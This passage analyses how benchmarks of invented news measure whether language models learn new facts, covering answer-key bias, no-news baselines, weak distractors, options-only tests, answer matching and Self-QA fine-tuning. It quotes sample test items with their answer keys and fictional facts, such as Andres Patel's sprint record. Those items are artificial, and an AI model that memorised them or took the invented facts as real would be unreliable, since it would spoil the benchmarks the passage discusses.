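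A model that both writes and filters the questions may also repeat its own mistakes. If GPT-4o misreads a sentence while writing the answer key and again while checking it, the wrong answer stays in the key. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, in which models take tests they generated themselves. They divided each model's score by the average score of seven models, then compared this ratio on the model's own test and on a human-written one. The ratio was higher on the model's own test by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

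To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues varied the wording, the choice of questions and the answer labels separately. Wrong labels accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The choice of questions and their wording mattered much less. The study used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators for some of these comparisons, so the exact shares are uncertain.

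The human check of NeoQA found few wrong answer keys among the answerable questions, so the largest source of this bias probably has little effect on them. The filter could still favour models that resemble GPT-4o, because it keeps questions GPT-4o can answer. Yuan and colleagues did not measure that effect separately.

Researchers can also leave less of the writing to the model. In *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark about human movement in video, Gemini 2.5 Flash only fills in fixed question templates, while rules derive the correct answer and distractors from annotations of the video. This method would suit time-span questions well. If the outline gave exact dates for both events, a program could calculate the interval, and a model wouldn't have to check its own arithmetic.

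## Answers the model can give without the news

A question is a poor test if the model could have found the answer without the news, even if only one answer is right. The no-news condition checks whether the model still chooses the right answer when the report is removed. For this check to work, the wording, options and instructions must stay the same. In New News, for example, the in-context prompt opens with "Given this news:" and the report, while the no-news prompt starts with the question.

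A model may answer correctly without the news because it already knew the fact, as a recent model knows that Donald Trump launched a cryptocurrency. It may also infer the answer from common sense or the wording of the question. Park and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 3B which statement about a function called PrimeC was true, without showing it the definition. The model guessed from the name that PrimeC produces prime numbers, and chose "always greater than or equal to 2" because 2 is the smallest prime. The guess was wrong, since PrimeC(9) is 4, but the option it chose is true of every number from 2 upwards. If a language model wrote the news and the questions, a similar model may also pick the right answer because it would have written the same thing.

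The distractor Bolt lowers the no-news score on the Patel question below chance, and other prior-answer distractors have the same effect. When Park and colleagues asked the smallest Qwen2.5 model which COVID variant resists vaccines best, it chose Omicron over the invented Sigma variant. Such distractors make a benchmark's average no-news score hard to interpret. Suppose a model always chooses the distractor on half of the questions and guesses the other half correctly 50% of the time. Its average is 25%, the chance level, although half of the questions are much too easy to guess. Researchers therefore need to check no-news scores for each question, or at least for each type of question.

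### NeoQA's blind test

Every person and organization in NeoQA is meant to be fictional, so GPT-4 Turbo should not have known the answers to its questions. Glockner and colleagues tested whether the model could choose the right answers without the articles. They gave it a random sample of multi-hop and time-span questions, removing the "unanswerable" option and reducing the other options to four. The model got 24.4% of the time-span questions right, which is about chance, but 53.6% of the multi-hop questions.

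These percentages are consistent with 61 and 134 right answers out of 250 questions of each type. The margin of error would then be about six percentage points, so luck cannot explain the multi-hop score. A model would score about the same if it had the right answer to 38% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest, since 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.25 is about 0.54.

Time spans are hard to guess because they depend on two dates that could easily have been different. GPT-4o had also filtered the time-span questions, but not the multi-hop ones. It dropped only 27 for being answerable without evidence, and even if GPT-4 Turbo had answered all 27 correctly, restoring them would raise its score only to about 27%, so the filter explains little of the difference.

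Glockner and colleagues read through the questions that GPT-4 Turbo had answered correctly and found no obvious giveaway in the wording or the options. They published three of the multi-hop questions, chosen at random:

- One is about the rise in voter turnout in a region that someone called Iras Danley praised as a blueprint for remote areas. The options are 15%, 28%, 35% and 45%, and the key is 35%.
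- Another is about the title of an installation by an artist who adapted her work to new guidelines, with an emphasis on sustainable materials. The key is "Rebirth in Motion", and the distractors are "Echoes of Harmony", "Resonance of Memories" and "Industrial Bloom".
- The last is about a problem that a clinic administrator mentioned and that an app for managing anonymized data could reduce. The key is a shortage of resources after delays in locating norovirus outbreaks. The distractors concern privacy experts, public opinion about privacy and encryption.

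The clinic question seems answerable without the news, because a clinic administrator is more likely to talk about an outbreak than about encryption, and only one option mentions a disease. "Rebirth" also fits sustainable materials fairly well. But common sense gives no reason to prefer 35% to 28%.

The model may have guessed the turnout question correctly by luck. If it had the answer to 38% of the questions and guessed the rest, about 39 of its 134 right answers were lucky guesses. Three right answers chosen at random would include at least one lucky guess about two-thirds of the time, so three examples are too few to show how the model found the answers.

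### Would a similar model have written the same answer?

Glockner and colleagues suspect that the score is high because of how they generated the data. GPT-4o wrote the stories, and a language model writes by repeatedly choosing a *token* (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution. The stories therefore tend to contain details to which GPT-4o assigns a high probability. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model from the same company, probably assigns similar probabilities, so it may choose 35% for the same reason that GPT-4o wrote it.

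This explanation is incomplete because GPT-4o also wrote the distractors, so something else must make the key more likely than they are. The reason may be the order of writing. GPT-4o could choose any turnout figure when it wrote the story, but it had to avoid that figure when it wrote the distractors later. The key would then often be GPT-4o's first choice.

Glockner and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. Several experiments could distinguish it from ordinary common sense, all of them without the articles:

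| Experiment | Result if common sense explains the score | Result if similarity to GPT-4o explains it |
|---|---|---|
| People answer the questions | Well above 25% | About 25% |
| A model from another developer answers them | Close to GPT-4 Turbo's score | Clearly lower |
| People or an unrelated model rewrite the facts and options, and GPT-4 Turbo answers again | Little change | A fall towards 25% |

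The experiment with people would be the most informative, because no large model is entirely unrelated to GPT-4o. Models from different developers learn from much of the same web text, some of which GPT models wrote. The rewriting experiment would need to change the answers as well as the wording. If a person rephrases the turnout question but leaves the answer at 35%, a model could still guess the number GPT-4o chose.

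Choosing the correct answers at random could keep models from beating chance without the news, whatever the cause. Researchers would write the question and four plausible options, then draw one option at random as the correct answer and edit the articles to match. Nothing in the question could then help predict the answer, so every model would average 25% without the news. NeoQA uses random draws to choose between versions of an event. Drawing individual facts this way would be harder because each one has to fit the rest of the story, but it should work well for turnout figures and the names of artworks.

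### Removing the questions a model can answer

Researchers can also run a blind test while building the benchmark and drop the questions that fail it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did this for FictionalQA. GPT-4o wrote five questions for each of the 1,500 documents, instructed to avoid answers that a reader could work out from real-world knowledge. It then attempted every question twice, once *blind*, with only the question, and once *informed*, with the document as well. Afterward, it graded its attempts against the document.

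If GPT-4o fails a question without the document but answers it correctly with the document, the question requires the document and can be answered from it. If GPT-4o fails both times, the question may be broken or just hard. Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o had failed without the document, and removed questions with identical wording. These two steps reduced 7,500 questions to 3,036. The researchers did not require GPT-4o to succeed with the document, so the experiments included some questions it could not answer either way.

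The blind attempt was open-ended, and GPT-4o could reply that it did not know. The researchers added the multiple-choice options only afterwards, which made some questions much easier. For example, a model that has never read about an invented phenomenon can still pick its discoverer if only one option is a person's name. Before any training on the documents, Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct answer to 954 of the 3,036 questions (31.4%), while random guessing would give about 759. The difference is far too large to be luck, so the filter did not stop models from answering some multiple-choice questions without the news. Some larger models also started above chance, including Google's Gemma models, which are not closely related to GPT-4o. Weak distractors probably explain much of this, so these results are little evidence for or against the hypothesis of Glockner and colleagues.

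Kirchenbauer and colleagues have since released another set of questions, with distractors written by GPT-5 mini, and average scores from four blind and four informed attempts at each question. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of lucky guesses. If a model guesses at random, a filter that removes every question it answers correctly in one blind attempt would discard a quarter of the sound questions, on average. A filter that requires four correct attempts would discard only one in 256.

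*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) used a similar filter on real news. It tested whether the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sell can teach models new facts. The researchers collected about 2,000 Associated Press articles from September 2024 and had GPT-4o write a question about each. GPT-4o then checked that the questions made sense on their own and concerned new facts. Finally, it tried to answer the questions without the articles, and the researchers removed those it got right. This left 277 questions, of which they used 50.

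One of their questions is how many batters the baseball pitcher Kumar Rocker struck out in his debut for the Texas Rangers. GPT-4o probably did not know the number, because it failed to answer. But pitchers rarely strike out more than ten batters in a game, so another model could guess correctly without having read about the debut.

The filter also used only GPT-4o, whereas the experiments covered five models, including two versions of Gemini. A question that GPT-4o cannot answer may be easy for a Gemini model with different training data. Wu and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing articles published after the training cutoffs of all five models.

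Another part of FineTuneBench covers renamed functions in a Python library. Here the paper checks each model separately and keeps only the questions whose original answer that model knew. This suits a test of whether models can replace old knowledge, but two models may face different questions, which makes their scores harder to compare.

Filtering also distorts the score of the model used to filter. Suppose GPT-4o guesses at random on 1,000 four-option questions, and researchers drop the 250 it gets right. Its recorded blind score on the other 750 is 0%, but if it guessed again, it would get about a quarter of them right. Researchers should repeat the no-news test after filtering, with every model they intend to evaluate. This takes little compute because the prompts contain no articles.

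### When real events overtake the news

Filter results also go out of date. The Qwen2.5 models predate Trump's meme coin, which launched on 17 January 2025. One question asks for a true statement about meme coins, and the correct answer is that a US president has launched one. Even after training on texts about the news, Qwen2.5 7B rejected this option on the grounds that such a launch would have been widely publicized. It then chose the claim that meme coins have existed since the 1960s, which it had just called incorrect.

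The launch was widely publicized, so a newer model can probably answer all five questions about the coin from memory, which would add 6.7 percentage points to its no-news score for events.

Another item has the opposite problem, because real events have since contradicted it. In the item, Canada wins the 2026 men's football World Cup by beating Brazil 3-2 in the final. Park and colleagues wrote it more than a year before the tournament, when no model could know the result. Canada actually lost 3-0 to Morocco in the round of 16 on 4 July 2026 (Karstens-Smith, 2026, *Canada ousted from World Cup with 3-0 loss to Morocco*). Spain won the final on 19 July, beating Argentina 1-0 in extra time (PBS News, 2026, *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0*).

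The Canadian victory gives a Qwen2.5 model a result missing from its training data, but for a model trained after July 2026, it contradicts one of the most heavily reported results of the year. If Spain is among the options, it is now a prior-answer distractor for the newer model. If Spain is not an option, that model has no true answer to choose without the news. Even with the news in the prompt, it may not choose Canada, because that answer contradicts its training data.

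The questions about the coin and the World Cup therefore both make newer models look worse at learning from news, for reasons unrelated to how well they read. A newer model gains less from the report about the coin because it can already answer the question, and it may gain less from the report about Canada because the report contradicts what it learned in training.

Distractors can also go out of date. In one item, an AI system becomes mayor of Helsinki in November 2027, and a distractor names Juhana Vartiainen as the current mayor. He was mayor when Park and colleagues wrote the question, and Qwen2.5 7B chose him even after training on paraphrases of the news. Daniel Sazonov replaced him in 2025, so a well-informed newer model has less reason to choose Vartiainen. The coding items will have similar problems once the software versions they describe come out. One describes a new feature in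 Python 3.17, a version that should appear in 2028 if Python keeps to its yearly schedule.

Real events cannot overtake NeoQA's dessert restaurant in the same way, but a model can learn the answers if the dataset ends up in its training data. Glockner and colleagues therefore released NeoQA in encrypted form, so that programs collecting web text for training don't pick up readable questions. This protection is incomplete because their paper includes several examples with the right answers marked. The same risk applies to New News, where a model trained on the paper might choose Andres Patel without seeing the report.

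Researchers who use an old benchmark should check its items against recent events and drop any that have come true or been disproved. This makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones, unless the researchers recalculate the old scores on the remaining items. Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed their pipeline so that others can generate a new dataset instead.

### How much the news helped

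The simplest way to use the no-news score is to subtract it. The *raw gain* is the accuracy with the news minus the accuracy without it. A model that already gets many questions right has less room to improve, so researchers can also calculate a *normalized gain*:

normalized gain = (accuracy with news − accuracy without news) / (1 − accuracy without news)

This divides the improvement by the largest improvement that was possible. The two measures can rank models differently, as in this invented example:

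| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without news | 25% | 60% |
| Accuracy with news | 80% | 92% |
| Raw gain | 55 points | 32 points |
| Normalized gain | 55/75 = 73% | 32/40 = 80% |

Model A has the larger raw gain, but Model B made better use of the news on the questions where it needed help. Suppose a model finds the answer in the report with probability *r*, and otherwise answers as it would have without the report and is right with probability *b*. Its accuracy with the news is *r* + (1 − *r*)*b*, so its raw gain is *r*(1 − *b*), which shrinks as the model gets better at guessing, even if *r* stays the same. Dividing the raw gain by 1 − *b* gives *r*, the quantity the researchers want.

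This reasoning assumes that reading the news never makes an answer worse. But on the Concorde question, a model may correctly name British Airways and Air France without the news, then switch to Japan Airlines after reading it. Such losses cancel some of the improvements in both measures, so counting them separately is useful. The normalized gain is also unstable when the no-news score is high. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right without the news, each additional right answer raises its normalized gain by 20 percentage points.

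With the NeoQA articles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 88% on multi-hop questions and 84% on time-span questions. Its raw gains over its blind scores were 34 and 60 points, but its normalized gains were closer, at 74% and 79%. These gains are approximate because the test with articles used a different sample and seven options instead of four. They still suggest that the articles helped about equally with both types, and that the raw gains differ mainly because multi-hop questions are easier to guess.

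For models trained on the news, Park and colleagues use a related measure called the *performance gap recovered*. It divides the gain from training by the gain from having the news in the prompt. If a model scores 20% without the news, 90% with it in the prompt and 55% after training, training has recovered half the gap. Questions the model cannot answer even with the news in the prompt therefore don't count against the training.

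Park and colleagues also report the best score from each training run, including the model's score before training, so the reported gain from training cannot be negative. For the small models, the score before training was often the best one, which means training had not helped in those runs.

A positive gain may not reflect new knowledge either. Wu and colleagues trained models on short profiles of fictional people, then asked them yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person weighs more than 150 pounds. GPT-4o mini improved the most of any model, from 38% to 45%, but random guessing would score about 50%. Its scores may be below 50% because it sometimes declined to answer, which counted as wrong. If it guessed on 76% of the questions before training and 90% afterwards, its score would rise from 38% to 45% without it learning anything from the profiles.

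## Wrong options that give the answer away

A model can also reach the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones. Suppose a question has *n* distractors and a model can rule out *k* of them at sight. If it guesses among the remaining options, its probability of being right is

1 / (*n* + 1 − *k*)

With three distractors, a random guess succeeds 25% of the time. Ruling out one distractor raises this to 33%. If two distractors are silly enough to rule out, the chance rises to 50%, the same as on a two-option question, and ruling out all three leaves only the correct answer.

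Adding options helps only if they are plausible. With nine distractors, two implausible ones raise the chance of a lucky guess from 10% to 12.5%, but eight raise it to 50%. NeoQA's "unanswerable" option gives some protection, because a model that rules out all five distractors still has to choose between that option and the key.

The formula assumes that the model never rules out the key. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) used a scoring rule without this assumption. They had models judge each option separately as true or false. A model scored 1/2 if it accepted the key and one distractor, and 1/3 if it accepted the key and two distractors. It scored 0 if it accepted only distractors, and 1/4, the same as a random guess, if it rejected every option.

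### Distractors borrowed from other questions

To make FictionalQA's questions multiple-choice, Kirchenbauer and colleagues took the wrong options for each question from the answers to the other questions. With 3,036 questions, this meant rating more than nine million pairs, so they used a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They gave it a question, its right answer and a candidate, and asked whether the candidate roughly matched the right answer in "parts of speech and grammatical form". The highest-rated candidates became the options. If the right answer was not among them, it replaced the lowest-rated one.

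The prompt did not include a check that the candidate was a plausible answer to the question or a check that it was wrong, and each omission led to a different fault.

One question is who discovered the Waterfall Whisper phenomenon. The options are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and Thomas Bright. Only Thomas Bright is a person, so a careful reader can pick the correct answer without seeing the news. "Western and Eastern" appears in 965 of the 3,036 option lists (about 32%), including those for other "who" questions. Wrong options like these raise the *floor*, the score a model can get without knowing anything about the event.

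Another question is what a diary became a symbol of. The key is "shared suffering", and one of the distractors is "shared suffering and humanity". Even a model that has learned the story well can't distinguish the answer the researchers count as correct from the other, so it will be right only about half the time. Paraphrases of the key lower the *ceiling*, the score a model can expect if it has learned everything in the stories. If a share *d* of the questions have one such paraphrase, the ceiling falls to 1 − *d*/2.

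Paraphrases were likely because different questions about one event often have similar answers. For example, "Lake Ypsilon" is the answer both to where the first test of the "Ring of Silence Protocol" took place and to where someone first built a sound-absorbing moat. Kirchenbauer and colleagues removed questions with identical wording but not questions with identical answers.

Some option lists give less away. For the question about the entrepreneur behind the AI-driven ice cream carts, the correct answer is Lila Sorvino and the wrong options are Dr. Lila Harrington, Lillian Abbott and FlavorSync AI. A reader can rule out only FlavorSync AI, which is not a person's name, and so has a 33% chance of guessing correctly.

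The option "Western and Eastern" explains at most part of the rise in the floor. A model that always ruled it out and otherwise guessed at random would score about 28%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.4% before training, even though it often ranked that option first.

The scoring method may be responsible. The researchers gave the model only the question and ranked the four options by the probability it assigned to each as a continuation, so the model could not compare them. Park and colleagues avoided this method in New News because it partly measures how familiar a phrase is. A model that sees all the options and reasons before answering would probably eliminate more of FictionalQA's distractors.

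Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases help explain why accuracy levelled off at around 50% after training, even for the largest models. The paraphrases are probably only part of the explanation, because with one in each affected question, the ceiling would fall to 50% only if every question were affected.

### Distractors written from scratch

GPT-5 mini could see the source document and the fictsheet when it wrote the distractors for FictionalQA's replacement questions, so it had the information it needed to avoid both faults. Kirchenbauer and colleagues say that the new questions have fewer of these problems. But their paper gives no overall averages for the blind and informed attempts, and all its multiple-choice experiments use the old questions, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Anyone with the dataset could calculate it.

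The new set may have a weakness of its own, because GPT-4o wrote the right answers and GPT-5 mini wrote the wrong ones. If the two models write differently, a test-taker might recognize the right answer by its style. Balepur and colleagues suspected a similar problem in HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. Of the three benchmarks they studied, HellaSwag was the easiest to answer from the options alone.

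Having several models write the wrong options may not add much variety. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that wrong options from different language models resembled one another but generally differed from those written by humans.

A fall in accuracy does not show that new distractors are better, either. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) used language models to check 12 benchmarks for faults. It also examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU with extra distractors written by a language model. These lowered accuracy, as intended, but they also introduced implausible options and second right answers, the same two faults as in FictionalQA. A second right answer makes a test look harder because models that choose it are marked wrong.

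### The options in New News

Some of the hand-written options in New News are very good. In the NumPy question, the error message is a strong distractor because it was the right answer before the update. The two wrong sums catch models that have learned the update but misinterpret the code.

The question about the addiplication of 3 and 4 is weaker, because one of its distractors, 24, does not result from any obvious mistake. A better choice would be 21, the result of multiplying the sum by the first number instead of the second.

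The item about the extraterrestrial signal asks, "Are we alone in the universe?" The options are roughly as follows:

- Yes, only Earth has life.
- Morse code signals suggest that we might not be alone.
- Life elsewhere is plausible, but there is no evidence so far.
- Space is empty and lifeless.

The third option is a good prior-answer distractor, but only the key mentions Morse code, which has no obvious connection with the question. A reader who has not seen the news may guess that such an odd detail was included because it is true. With the news in the prompt, a model can find the key by matching the words "Morse code", without understanding what the astronomer discovered. A distractor saying that the Morse code signals came from a satellite would prevent this.

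In the Patel question, the correct answer is the only unfamiliar name. A model might infer that a question writer would include an unknown runner only if he had just broken the record. Replacing Johnson and Lewis with two invented sprinters would remove this clue while keeping Bolt as the prior answer.

A model fine-tuned on the report might choose "Andres Patel" only because the name is familiar, even if the wrong options are also invented names. Researchers could take the wrong options from other reports in the same training data. All the names would then be familiar, and the model would have to remember which person ran the race.

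The question about Trump's cryptocurrency has a different weakness. It asks whether it is plausible for a US president to launch a meme coin. Two distractors answer no, one because it would be illegal and the other because it would be far-fetched. The third answers "maybe", but only for official purposes. The correct answer is the only clear yes, and it adds that Trump has already launched one. If a distractor also answered yes but named another president, choosing correctly would require knowledge of who launched the coin.

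### Learning from wrong answers

A prior-answer distractor makes wrong answers more informative. A model trained on the Patel report that answers Bolt has probably kept the old fact, while one that answers Lewis is more likely to be guessing. If all three distractors were invented sprinters, no answer would reveal that a model had kept the old fact.

Researchers can use this to estimate how often a model guesses. Suppose a model answers the Patel question 100 times, choosing Patel 45 times, Bolt 39 times, and Johnson and Lewis 8 times each. If guesses are spread evenly over the four options, about 8 of the answers for Patel and 8 of those for Bolt were also guesses. This leaves 37 answers based on the news, 31 based on the old record and 32 guesses. The estimate is rough, because models do not guess evenly and may find Lewis more plausible than Johnson. But a score of 45% alone would not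 show whether a model mostly guesses or mostly keeps the old fact.

Wrong answers are informative in ordinary benchmarks too. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, analysed the probabilities that 189 models assigned to each option in 31,554 questions. Their method estimates how the probability of each option changes with a model's ability. For example, models with partial knowledge might give a wrong option a high probability when the weakest and strongest models do not. Including which wrong option a model preferred roughly doubled the *Fisher information* per question, a measure of how precisely the answers determine a model's ability. A ranking of the models based only on their wrong answers nearly matched the ranking based on all the data, with a rank correlation of 0.943. These results do not show that wrong answers reveal outdated knowledge, because that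 depends on what the wrong options are.

In NeoQA, when Glockner and colleagues removed the articles that contained the answer to a multi-hop question, the correct response was to decline. Models that answered anyway chose one of the five distractors in 53% to 78% of their errors. They chose the original answer in the other 22% to 47%, apart from a few unreadable responses. A random choice among the six wrong options would pick the original answer only 17% of the time. The models may have inferred the answer from the remaining articles, or the options may have made it easier to guess.

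Counting wrong answers can also identify distractors that serve no purpose. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) cites a guideline from educational testing that each distractor should attract about 5% of test-takers, except on very easy questions. The best place to check this in an invented-news benchmark is the no-news condition, because a model that has read the report should ignore every distractor.

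The check needs many answers, though. Park and colleagues asked six models each question five times, which gives 30 answers per question in each condition. Even if those answers were independent, a distractor with a 5% chance of being chosen each time would have about a 21% chance of never being chosen.

### Testing the options without the question

In an *options-only test*, the model sees the answer options but neither the news nor the question. If it beats chance, something about the options points to the correct answer. The no-news condition can't isolate this because the question's wording may also help the model.

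Researchers had previously trained models on incomplete questions to look for such clues. Balepur and colleagues showed in 2024 that general language models could find them from a few examples in the prompt. They tested four models on three benchmarks, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer position. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for a Llama 2 model on HellaSwag.

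Balepur and colleagues then looked for the cause. To test whether the models had memorized the benchmarks, they kept the question but made all four options identical, left them blank or removed them. A model could then know the correct letter only from memory, and accuracy fell to about the baseline. Judging each option separately did not fully explain the results either, so the models were probably also comparing the options with one another. Sometimes they could also work out the missing question.

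Newer models are good at picking the right answer from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models and read samples of their written reasoning. GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of the items in ARC, a school science test, without seeing the questions. Some of the reasoning was superficial, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In other cases, the models guessed the question from the options and then answered it. Among the ARC samples where a model tried this, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time when its answer was right and 9% when its answer was wrong.

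Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that answering correctly without seeing the question is not always a flaw. A model that infers a science question from its options and answers it correctly has shown some knowledge of science. *BenchMarker* applies this idea by having three models answer from the options alone and guess the question. It reports a shortcut only if the models choose the correct answer but their guess does not match the real question.

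This defence is much weaker for invented news. In the NumPy item, the options [3, 7], [4, 6] and 10 are the row sums, column sums and total of the same small table, and the error message mentions "dim". A clever model could reconstruct most of the question from these options, but it wouldn't know whether NumPy accepts "dim", because only the news contains that fact. Common sense might help with some items, but a benchmark of invented news is supposed to prevent that too. A high options-only score is therefore a problem even if the model guessed the question.

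Prompting a model may also miss some of the clues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen model to pick the key from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not been trained on. It did far better than chance on several well-known benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
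|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

On MMLU-Pro, the same model scored only 23% when Chandak and colleagues prompted it without this training. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers had selected to reduce such shortcuts, so removing the clues that one method finds may leave many that another method can find.

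These scores measure how much the options give away, but not how much a model relies on those clues. A model that can see the question may ignore them and answer it properly. The training also needs many examples, so it would be feasible with FictionalQA's 3,036 questions but hard with the 375 in New News, where prompting strong models is more practical.

The clues are sometimes easy to remove. One ARC question asks which object could best demonstrate a reaction that releases heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. When shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because the other things belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle instead. This is only one example, but it supports the old test-writing rule that all the options should be the same kind of thing.

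Song and Park do the opposite to find broken questions. They replace the distractors with unrelated city names, which should make the key obvious, and have people review any questions that models still get wrong. In an invented-news benchmark, researchers could do this with the report in the prompt. If a model fails with the original options but succeeds with the cities, one of the original distractors may also be correct. "Western and Eastern" already makes some FictionalQA questions too easy in the same way. City names would not suit questions about places, where a city might be a plausible answer.

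### Letting the model write its own answer

In *answer matching*, the model sees no options, so it cannot find the answer by elimination. It writes its own answer, and a second model compares this with the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested the method on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's π, which, like Fleiss's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Multiple-choice scores reached only 0.26, mostly because the model chose the right option for problems it could not solve without the options. Answer matching reached 0.97, even with a grading model of 1.7 billion parameters.

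Answer matching would solve both of FictionalQA's problems. "Western and Eastern" would no longer help anyone guess the answer, and a grader could accept "shared suffering and humanity" as correct for the diary question. It could also keep the main advantage of a prior-answer distractor. If the grader compares each answer to the Patel question with both "Andres Patel" and "Usain Bolt", researchers can still see when a model names the old record holder.

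Kirchenbauer and colleagues used answer options so that a model would not have to produce the exact answer. This makes sense for small models early in training, which may recognize a fact before they can state it. Glockner and colleagues kept options in NeoQA to avoid the cost of grading answers with a model and to reduce the risk of marking a valid answer wrong when a question has several interpretations.

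Cost now looks like a weak reason to prefer multiple choice to answer matching. Chandak and colleagues found that, across 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, and sometimes less. Models wrote longer responses when they had options, often solving the problem first and then checking each option, and the extra length cost more than the grading did.

The ambiguity argument is stronger. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions they reviewed from two benchmarks because, without the options, the questions were too vague or had several right answers. Some New News questions would have the same problem. "Who is recognized as the fastest men's 100 m runner in the world?" works without options, but a question that asks for a true statement about meme coins does not, because it has countless right answers. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether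 the grader would accept several answers at once or a deliberately vague one.

A compromise is to show the options only after the model has reasoned. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared formats across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance without options if the models reasoned before seeing the options. In New News, models see the options first and then write out their reasoning, so they can eliminate wrong answers as they reason. Reversing the order would be easy for the Patel and NumPy questions. Questions that ask which statement is true would still need their options from the start, so they would need better distractors instead.

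## Giving the model the news in the prompt or through training

With the news in the prompt, the task is close to a reading comprehension test. A model fine-tuned on the news has to retrieve it from its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and then apply it.

Models can fail to use news whether it is given in the prompt or through training. Park and colleagues gave the smallest Qwen2.5 model an invented report about Luminiflora, the first natural plant known to emit visible light, and asked which of fireflies, flowers, fungi or mammals cannot glow. The model chose flowers, even though the report had ruled out that answer. *Do Language Models Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?* tested models on networks of synthetic facts and found that in-context performance declined as the reasoning became more complex.

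Models can fail quite differently after training. In one coding item, version 2.60 of Git, a program for tracking changes to code, can merge conflicting edits with a strategy called "ai". After plain fine-tuning on this news, the largest Qwen2.5 model answered that "ai" is not a valid strategy name, reasoning competently from what it knew about Git before the training.

### Four ways to train on a report

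Park and colleagues tested six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They first trained on the raw text of the reports, which worked poorly, so they turned each report into short conversations. They compared four kinds:

| Method | User's message | Reply the model learns to give |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | A request to hear about the topic | The report itself |
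| Paraphrases | A request to hear about the topic | The report in other words |
| Implications | A request to hear about the topic | A paragraph on what the report implies |
| Self-QA | A question about the report | Reasoning and an answer |

In the last three methods, the model writes its own training material. For Self-QA, it reads the report and writes ten questions in a row, each of which may cover a different aspect. In a separate conversation, it sees the report and one of these questions, and answers as if it had known the news all along. The researchers then remove the report and train the model on the question and answer. This teaches the model to give from memory an answer for which it previously needed the report.

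Park and colleagues fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They used 1,024 conversations per report, or 15,360 for the 15 reports in a subject area. They trained on the full set four times, with 16 conversations per step, for 3,840 steps.

### What the models learned

Self-QA was consistently the best of the four methods. With the larger models, it came close to in-context accuracy in mathematics and coding, but a clear gap remained in discoveries, leaderboards and events. Plain fine-tuning fell far short of in-context accuracy at most model sizes.

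The performance gap recovered is the gain from training divided by the gain from having the report in the prompt. It is unstable for small models, which gain little from the report in the prompt. If that gain is only 5 points, one more right answer among 75 questions raises the measure by 27 percentage points. The measure can also rise when a model has only forgotten old answers. Suppose a model scores 5% before training, because it usually picks prior-answer distractors such as Bolt, and 90% with the news in the prompt. If training only makes it forget the old answers and guess at random, its score rises to 25%. It has then recovered 20/85, or 24%, of the gap without learning any news.

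One possible reason questions work better than the report itself is that plain fine-tuning teaches the model to recite the report when someone mentions its topic, usually the main person or thing in it. If the topic is Andres Patel, the model learns to recall the record when given his name, but the test question gives the record and asks for the name. Paraphrases change the wording of the reply but keep the same kind of request, which may be why they helped little.

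Yu and Ji (2024) give a more general explanation in *Information Association for Language Model Updating by Mitigating LM-Logical Discrepancy*. If Tom is from New York, he is from the US, but a writer who states the first fact seldom goes on to state the second, so a language model may give the second sentence a low probability after the first. Training on one sentence therefore does little to teach the model others that follow from it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues likewise note in *Self-Tuning* that models trained on new documents often cannot easily extract the knowledge they have stored.

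The published training examples also suggest why mathematics benefited more than events. One Self-QA question about the sumgit transform asks what follows if the result *g*(*n*) is constant. The model has to use the definition to work out that *f* must be zero after the first term. By contrast, a question about the Japan Airlines report asks how supersonic flights might harm the environment. The model could have written the answer (fuel consumption, noise and damage to the ozone layer) without the report, so training on it teaches little about which airline has the jet.

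Implications have the same problem even in mathematics. A paragraph on the sumgit transform recommends it for signal processing, epidemiology, finance and several other fields, but contains no worked example. This explanation is tentative because it rests on a few examples. Researchers could test it by having models write only questions that nobody could answer without the report.

Self-generated material can go wrong in other ways. One answer in the New News training data ignores its question about Canada's World Cup score and describes the Canadian flag instead. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) reports that conspicuous features of a source text can dominate the choice of questions, and that instructions hidden in the text can steer the answers.

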